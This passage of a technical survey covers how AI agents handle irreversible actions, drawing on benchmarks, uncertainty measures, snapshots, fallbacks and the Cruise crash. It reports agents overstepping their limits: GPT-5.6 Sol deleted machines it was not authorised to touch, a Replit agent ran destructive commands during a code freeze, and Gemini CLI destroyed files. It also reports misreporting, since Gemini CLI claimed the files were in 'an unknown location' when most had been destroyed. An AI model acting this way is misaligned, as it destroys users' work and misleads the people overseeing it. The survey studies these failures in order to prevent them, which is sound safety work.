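All three depend on the particular system. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds a database called `orders_test`. If 95% of databases with such names are disposable, a model that is 95% sure has judged the evidence correctly. But an agent that deletes 100 such databases on 100 systems will destroy about five that matter. More training text could make the 95% estimate more accurate, but it couldn't identify those five, because the name is the same whether or not the database matters, just as the image was the same with and without the clear plastic lip. Unlike the clearing robot, a software agent can often check with a read-only command, such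 as one that lists the latest backups.

People also disagree about reversibility when they judge it without a particular system in mind. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from actions that change nothing to actions that nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi mostly approved ratings that the AI system had proposed, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of either set of ratings.

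### Tests of whether agents hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software systems. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should do the task in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. It scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

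Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Agents were much better at acting when they should (80.6%) than at holding back when they should (59.1%). These models all predate the summer of 2026, so current ones may do better.

The agents were not noticeably more careful when a task called for changing the system. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that called only for information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

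Some evidence suggests that agents do take reversibility into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on reversible and irreversible versions of an action, giving them incomplete results that could hide a second match for the user's request. With one form of incomplete result, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. But agents can mention a second match too late. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B cancelled something after a tool had returned a single page of results, its final message, sent after the cancellation had gone through, mentioned the other match.

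OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lets readers compare general and local knowledge in the same three models. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming financial transactions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirming high-stakes communication | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Not overwriting the user's changes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In the first two tests, the agent can tell from the kind of action alone that it should follow its confirmation rules. In the third, OpenAI inserted a user's changes into the files while the agent worked. Overwriting a file is routine for a coding agent, and it does harm only if the file contains someone else's work. The lower scores on the third test fit the idea that models struggle with local facts, although that test may also be harder for other reasons.

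Training on such cases can help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), even a simple request like "clean the folder" can involve a destructive command. OpenAI therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

Newer models have improved considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse. Every task had a safe solution. Some runs included a policy on when the agent should ask the user for approval.

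| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, yet in these workplaces it made unauthorized ones at a rate of 7.4% even with the policy. An agent that knows payments need approval can still make an unauthorized one if it misjudges which payment the user has approved. The zero rates for destructive actions are encouraging but don't rule out rare failures. If a model causes no damage in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

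### Mistaken beliefs and exceeded permissions

An agent can destroy data because it is wrong about the system or because it goes beyond what the user allowed. Both failures have occurred outside tests.

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was experimenting with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Slashdot reports that he asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the move commands that followed overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because a command to move a file into a missing folder may instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first.

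The agent was trying to do what Gupta had asked, and it was right that moving files is generally harmless, but one false belief about a folder made the moves irreversible. It also misreported the damage. In a message that Gupta published in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent said the files were in "an unknown location", when most of them no longer existed.

A year later, several users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex lost files while using GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave an explanation that Willison (2026) published on 16 July. He said the model tried to change `$HOME`, which normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting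 user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare.

Deleting a temporary folder is normally harmless, so this was also a false belief about the system. The explanation may not cover every report. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, from it-daily, quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost an entire production database. A mix-up over a personal folder doesn't obviously explain that loss.

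The GPT-5.6 system card describes a different kind of failure that occurred while OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized the agent to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

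Here the agent may have had no false belief about what deletion does, but it exceeded its permission. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to agents being eager to finish the task and treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. The AI Incident Database also lists a Replit agent that reportedly ran unauthorized destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

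A detector that measures the agent's doubt about the system might catch the first kind of failure, but the second kind can occur even when the agent has no doubt. A program could prevent the second kind by comparing the machines named in a delete command with those the user authorized.

### Measuring a model's doubt

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it, for example, how confident it is that a folder has a backup. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence models stated tended to be too high. In one comparison, methods that asked for the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities reached 0.605. The models in that study are now several generations old.

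Token probabilities give a second signal. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses these probabilities to decide when a robot should ask a person:

1. The model lists several possible next actions and labels each with a letter.
2. The method reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
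3. It keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold, set by conformal prediction on example tasks.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.2, both pass and the robot asks which bowl to use. This works because the ambiguity is visible in the instruction and the scene. But if an agent wrongly assumes that a folder has a backup, "delete the folder" might get a probability of 0.97 and be the only action that passes, so the agent wouldn't ask. As with other conformal thresholds, the guarantee covers only tasks that resemble the calibration examples.

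A third signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning and compute

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Suppose an engineer asks ten times which database a password opens. If six answers mean the test database and four mean the real one, $H$ is 0.67. If all ten mean the test database, $H$ is 0. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

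The method is designed to detect wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change from one sample to the next. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Resampling might not have helped Gemini CLI, because if nothing in the session record showed that the folder was missing, most samples would have continued as if it existed.

Asking a different model helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

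Agents' mistakes overlap too. In 16 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, nearly every model completed the task it should have done, but at most one of the 17 held back when it should have. A vote among all 17 would have approved the wrong action in most of those cases. If none of the models is given the decisive fact, their agreement is not evidence about it. A second model is more useful if it can inspect the system directly.

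### Inspecting the system first

The most direct check is to read the relevant fact from the system before acting. If Gemini CLI had listed the parent folder's contents after trying to create the new folder, the listing would have shown that it was missing. An agent can also check which server a password connects to, or when the last backup finished.

An agent can receive a warning and still proceed. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. It is therefore safer to have an ordinary program check whether an action's conditions are met and block the action if they aren't. For example, a short script could block any file move unless the destination folder exists, regardless of what the model predicts, but someone has to think of that condition in advance.

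POLAR, a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, applies this idea to customer-service agents. People first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, if at all. Before each change, the program reads the recorded state of the system and looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and takes the lowest:

$$\varphi = \min_{u \in \pi} \varphi(u),$$

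where $\pi$ is the undo sequence and $u$ is a step in it. POLAR refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. If two steps restore a booking fully but a third costs a large cancellation fee and scores 0.5, the whole sequence scores 0.5 and the agent may not act.

With this gate, the average task score rose in eight of 18 combinations of models and domains. On airline tasks it rose for four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18, but on retail tasks it fell by about 0.2 for the two strongest models. Many legitimate requests require changes that aren't fully reversible, and a gate based only on reversibility blocks those too. Task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented. If the handwritten rules wrongly classify an action as reversible, the gate will make the same mistake every time.

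An inspection also can't reveal what the system doesn't record, such as whether a colleague still needs the folder. A listed backup may be damaged. The system may also change after the inspection, for example if someone saves new work on a machine that was idle a minute earlier.

### Dry runs

A dry run prepares a command's action without carrying it out. For a deletion, it prints the files that the command would remove. In the `$HOME` case, a dry run would have printed the location of the user's personal folder instead of a temporary one. In the remote machines case, it would have listed machines 5, 6 and 7, and a program could have compared this list with the user's request.

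A dry run is reliable only if the real command runs under the same conditions. If the agent changes `$HOME` in one session and deletes the folder from another, the dry run and the real command may refer to different places. One important file is also easy to miss in a list of 40,000 temporary ones.

A command that looks harmless may still be unsafe to test. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with `SELECT`, which normally only reads data, can call functions that do more than read. Some actions also have no meaningful dry run. An email preview, for example, shows the text and the address but not what the recipient will do with the email.

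### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the system's state taken before an action. Restoring it can undo some actions that would otherwise be irreversible, so it helps even when the model is certain but wrong. The copy has to be finished before the action starts and stored where the action can't reach it. If a copy of a personal folder is stored inside that folder, deleting the folder also deletes the copy.

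Waghmare and Sufi tested how well restoring a snapshot works when other people keep using the system. After an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it too. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A method that merged the versions undid the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, it did not merge them. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had added to the table later.

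They also found an exception in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. If the agent had saved a version while merging two lines of work, undoing it by the documented method did not restore everything. Engineers therefore have to test the restoration, not just check that a copy exists.

Snapshots also work for only some actions. Waghmare and Sufi simulated snapshots for 59 recorded additions to files, and only 15 met their conditions for a private copy that the agent could restore. All 15 were restored exactly. Restoring a copy cannot undo a disclosure or return money from another person's account.

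Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make matters worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's record of events, which engineers can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse. If they restore an agent to the moment before it made a payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no record of sending it and may pay again.

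## Falling back on cautious behaviour

An alarm prevents harm only if the agent then does something safer than what it had planned. A software agent can sometimes restore a snapshot, but a robot can't restore a broken glass. It needs a *fallback*, the cautious behaviour an agent switches to when an alarm goes off. Engineers commonly use four kinds:

- The agent stops and takes no further action.
- It returns to a state like those in its training data.
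- It hands control to a recovery policy, which is a separate policy trained to move away from danger.
- It asks a mentor what to do, or lets the mentor take over.

A fallback helps only under certain conditions:

1. The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm.
2. The fallback is itself safe in the new state.
3. Any mentor answers correctly and soon enough.
4. The cost is bearable, including the cost of false alarms.

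How early the alarm must come depends on the fallback. Suppose the clearing robot's arm pushes a glass at 0.3 metres per second and then stops instantly. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the glass slides another 2.3 centimetres. It tips when it sticks out 3.5 centimetres over the edge, so the arm must stop before the glass sticks out more than 1.2 centimetres. The arm travels 3 centimetres between decisions, so it can pass that point before its next decision. If the fallback is to ask a person who takes ten seconds to answer, the arm must stop while it waits, so asking usually works only where stopping is safe.

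### The Cruise accident

A robot arm that stops above a table usually does no harm, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or get hit from behind. Cruise, a robotaxi company, therefore programmed its driverless cars to pull over after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

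A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one on the technical causes. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other driver hits the pedestrian. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her completely. |
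| −0.25 s | The car's software sends commands to steer and brake. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies this as a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
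| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest. |

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay still based partly on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified the collision as lateral, so it chose to pull over. Pulling over may be sensible after a scrape with another car, but it was not safe with a person under the wheels.

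The car stopped too late to prevent the first impact, but staying stopped would have prevented the dragging. It waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so the remote staff had no chance to intervene. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move. The commissioned technical analysis also conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

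The software chose the fallback using the same perception that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The car's body hid her from some of its sensors, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped dragging her because it detected a spinning wheel, a signal that didn't depend on recognising a person. Without that signal, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

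Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this collision. But sudden stops can also be dangerous. In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from behind. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the braking could increase the risk of a crash.

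### Returning to familiar states

A robot that has learned a way back can retreat instead of stopping where it is. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues use a method that trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the backward policy returns the robot to states like those in human demonstrations. If a waiter in the demonstrations always kept glasses at least 10 centimetres from the edge, the backward policy could pull back a glass that was 8 centimetres from it.

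This works only while a safe way back exists. The way back can also lead through states the agent doesn't know, which is why UNISafe's arm stalled in the simulated globe-and-vase task in *When World Models Lie*. The fallback policy took over when the ensemble disagreed too much, but it often moved the arm into other unfamiliar states, where the ensemble again disagreed too much.

Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement is more common in a task like this, with detailed camera images, many possible movements and frequent contact with objects. Their own filter doesn't treat unfamiliar states as failures. Its fallback policy pulled the arm away from the vase until the estimated safety rose, and then the ordinary policy took over again. Some runs still didn't finish, because nobody had trained the ordinary policy to resume after an interruption.

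They argue that a stall is less harmful than a failure, since toppling a vase is irreversible and a stalled arm can still continue. This is a good reason to accept some stalls, but how much they matter depends on how often they happen. If the clearing robot needed a person to restart it at every tenth table, the café might switch the detector off.

### Recovery policies that depend on the same critic

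A recovery policy can inherit the error that made it necessary. In SEVI, the recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate or its uncertainty reaches a threshold. Shithil and Liu trained that policy with the reward

$$r_t^{\text{rec}} = -\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t),$$

so it earns more when the same critic estimates a lower risk. Suppose the critic wrongly estimates a risk of 0.02 for pushing a glass towards a rimless edge. It estimates 0.06 for pulling the glass back, because the gripper might knock something over. The push earns −0.02 and the pull earns −0.06, so the reward favours the push.

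The reward also leaves out the critic's uncertainty. High uncertainty about an estimate of 0.02 can trigger the recovery policy, but the reward is still computed as if the estimate were correct. The critic's outputs then determine when recovery ends, because the ordinary policy regains control once its proposed actions pass both thresholds.

Shithil and Liu have good reasons for much of this design. A robot needs recovery actions when it is close to failure, where learning by trial and error could damage it, so they trained the recovery policy on recordings of people steering the robot by remote control from near-failure states back to safety. They used 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. The training also penalised actions that differed from what the people had done, to discourage actions that the recordings didn't support. Without a recovery policy, a filter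 would have to search for another action that the critic accepts, which might not move the robot away from danger. They left uncertainty out of the reward so that uncertainty would determine only when to intervene.

The human recordings limit the error that the recovery policy inherits from the critic. If people always pulled the glass back, the penalty discourages pushing it, even if the critic scores pushing higher. But on a table unlike any in the recordings, the recovery policy has to generalise, as the critic does, and it can make the same mistake.

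In the experiments, recovery clearly helped. The table gives the average number of unsafe events while the robot learned each task. Both versions with recovery used the same recovery policy.

| Task | No recovery | Recovery triggered by a single critic | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 270 | 220 | 154 |
| Nut | 450 | 358 | 310 |
| USB | 56 | 35 | 15 |

SEVI also had the highest success rate on every task, so the interventions did not prevent the robot from learning. On the USB task, Shithil and Liu tried two recovery behaviours. With each, using both risk and uncertainty roughly halved unsafe events compared with using risk alone. They did not compare their recovery policy with one trained on an independent signal, such as measured force, so the results don't show how many of the remaining unsafe events came from relying on the same critic. They acknowledge that SEVI can't guarantee zero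 violations and that, early in training, control may switch back and forth near the boundary of failure.

### Agents that ask too late

A mentor can know things the agent doesn't, and a person can also undo some things the agent can't. Xie and colleagues built PAINT for robots that need someone to pick up a dropped object or turn them the right way up. PAINT trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still recover from its current state. When that estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment.

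The person also has to tell the agent which of its recent states were irreversible, but needs to label only a few of them. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the agent can ask about the middle state of its recording, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat. For a recording of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten questions. In a maze, PAINT needed 3,260 answers to label 200,000 states.

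On two object-handling tasks, the agent requested 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer as it learned to avoid irreversible states. But PAINT requests help only after its classifier predicts that the agent is already stuck. In the maze, the agent then took random actions to gather more information about irreversible states, which improved learning. This is reasonable when someone can reset the agent, but not when a robot is handling glasses it must not break. Xie and colleagues also warn that if the agent first encounters irreversible states late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise them and greatly delay the request.

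Agents that are supposed to ask for help beforehand can also ask too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent in CoinRun, the video game that Kenton and colleagues had used. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right instead of to get the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. A second agent, trained on such levels, acted as the mentor.

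The first agent asked for help when its action probabilities indicated unusual uncertainty. Even rare questions improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and seldom when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. Novelty detectors did better, especially one that used the agent's internal features. Yet asking at random beat all the uncertainty-based methods and roughly matched the best novelty detector at the same number of questions. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions brought advice earlier in the level, before the agent made its mistake.

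To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained two policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random asking, and their behaviour suggested why the other methods had done poorly. The policy that saw the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin, because running right had been enough in training.

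### Learning when to yield to an expert

CoinRun is only one game, so random asking might have done well there by chance. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, a method decided whether the agent or an expert should act, and each step under the expert's control carried a fixed penalty. The methods had no access to the expert or the test conditions during training.

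No method scored best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of the agent's uncertainty outperformed a novelty detector in 10 of the 19. An engineer therefore has to test methods on the task rather than choose one by its general reputation.

Testing requires some substitute for the unfamiliar conditions. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the training tasks and let the fully trained agent act as its expert. Methods tuned this way had the best score in 14 of the 19 environments. The researchers also trained policies with access to the real expert and test conditions, and these did substantially better in 10 environments. Better methods for deciding when to ask are therefore possible. However, those policies learned from mistakes in the test conditions, and an agent can't safely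 learn this way when its actions are irreversible.

### When language models ask

Language-model agents can phrase a question, but they often fail to notice that they need to ask one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. Agents could ask a language model playing the human for these facts, but it supplied a fact only if the question was about it.

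Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when given all the facts at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing facts. On programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on those tasks, asked about 61%. Newer models may do better, and models can be trained to ask better questions. A smaller model rewarded for relevant questions asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

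An agent may also be less careful when it acts than when it gives an opinion. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) first asked ten models whether to take a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in reversibility, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. The share of trials in which a model chose to act was 17 to 63 percentage points lower when the action was irreversible, although some pairs also differed in other ways.

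The models then carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause isn't clear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission and did not show the proposed action.

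Written rules worked much better. In a separate test, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined the answer. Engineers can therefore write down when the agent must ask for known kinds of irreversible action. But a rule such as "ask before deleting anything without a backup" still depends on the agent knowing whether a backup exists.

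A more flexible approach lets the agent compare the expected loss from acting with the loss from asking a question. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps updating its estimated chance of success and defers to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. This works only if the estimate is accurate. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a failure and 1 for a question. An agent that puts its chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 expects to lose 0.1, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is actually 100, and it should have asked.

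A question is also more disruptive when the mentor is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies one person who supervises several agents, where a question from one agent takes attention away from the others. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits. A robot holding a glass over an edge has nothing else it can do in the meantime, so it needs a mentor who is available immediately.

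### What a detector is worth

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how misses and false alarms affect the penalty for asking. Suppose 1% of the states an agent meets are uncovered, and acting in one of them without help has a 10% chance of causing harm. The harm carries a penalty of 1,000, and each question carries a penalty of 1. The mentor always prevents the harm when asked, and covered states are safe.

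An agent that never asks loses $0.01\times 0.1\times 1{,}000 = 1$ per decision on average. An agent that always asks also pays 1 per decision. Now let a detector decide when to ask. If it misses a share $m$ of the uncovered states and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the covered ones, the average cost is

$$\underbrace{0.01\,m\times 100}_{\text{harm}} + \underbrace{0.01\,(1-m)}_{\text{useful questions}} + \underbrace{0.99\,f}_{\text{needless questions}} = 0.01 + 0.99\,(m+f).$$

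With 57% misses and 5% false alarms, this is about 0.62, which is 38% cheaper than either extreme. If false alarms stay at 5%, the cost changes with the miss rate as follows:

| Share of uncovered states missed | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.36 |
| 57% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.85 |
| 95% | 1.00 |

A miss rate of 57% is realistic, since the ensemble of five critics missed that share of unsafe runs in the shifted USB task. But the ensemble also flagged 15% of safe runs, and including these false alarms raises the cost to 0.72.

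The detector helps here only if its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to less than 1. When it cannot distinguish two worlds, the rates add up to exactly 1, so using it is no better than asking questions at random.

The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is a loss of 100,000, the expected loss per decision is 100 if the agent never asks, about 57 if it uses the detector with 57% misses, and still 1 if it always asks. A detector with 5% false alarms does better than always asking only if it misses less than 1% of uncovered states. If the harm is a loss of only 100, the expected loss is 0.10 if the agent never asks and 0.11 with the detector, so the agent would do better without it. A detector with a high miss rate is therefore useful when the possible loss is moderate, but when it is very large the agent should ask every time, if the mentor can keep up.

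Mentors also make mistakes. If the mentor fails to prevent one harm in ten, then in the original example always asking leads to a loss of 1.10, which is higher than the loss from never asking. The detector's loss rises from 0.62 to 0.67, and most of the 0.67 still comes from cases where the agent never asked.
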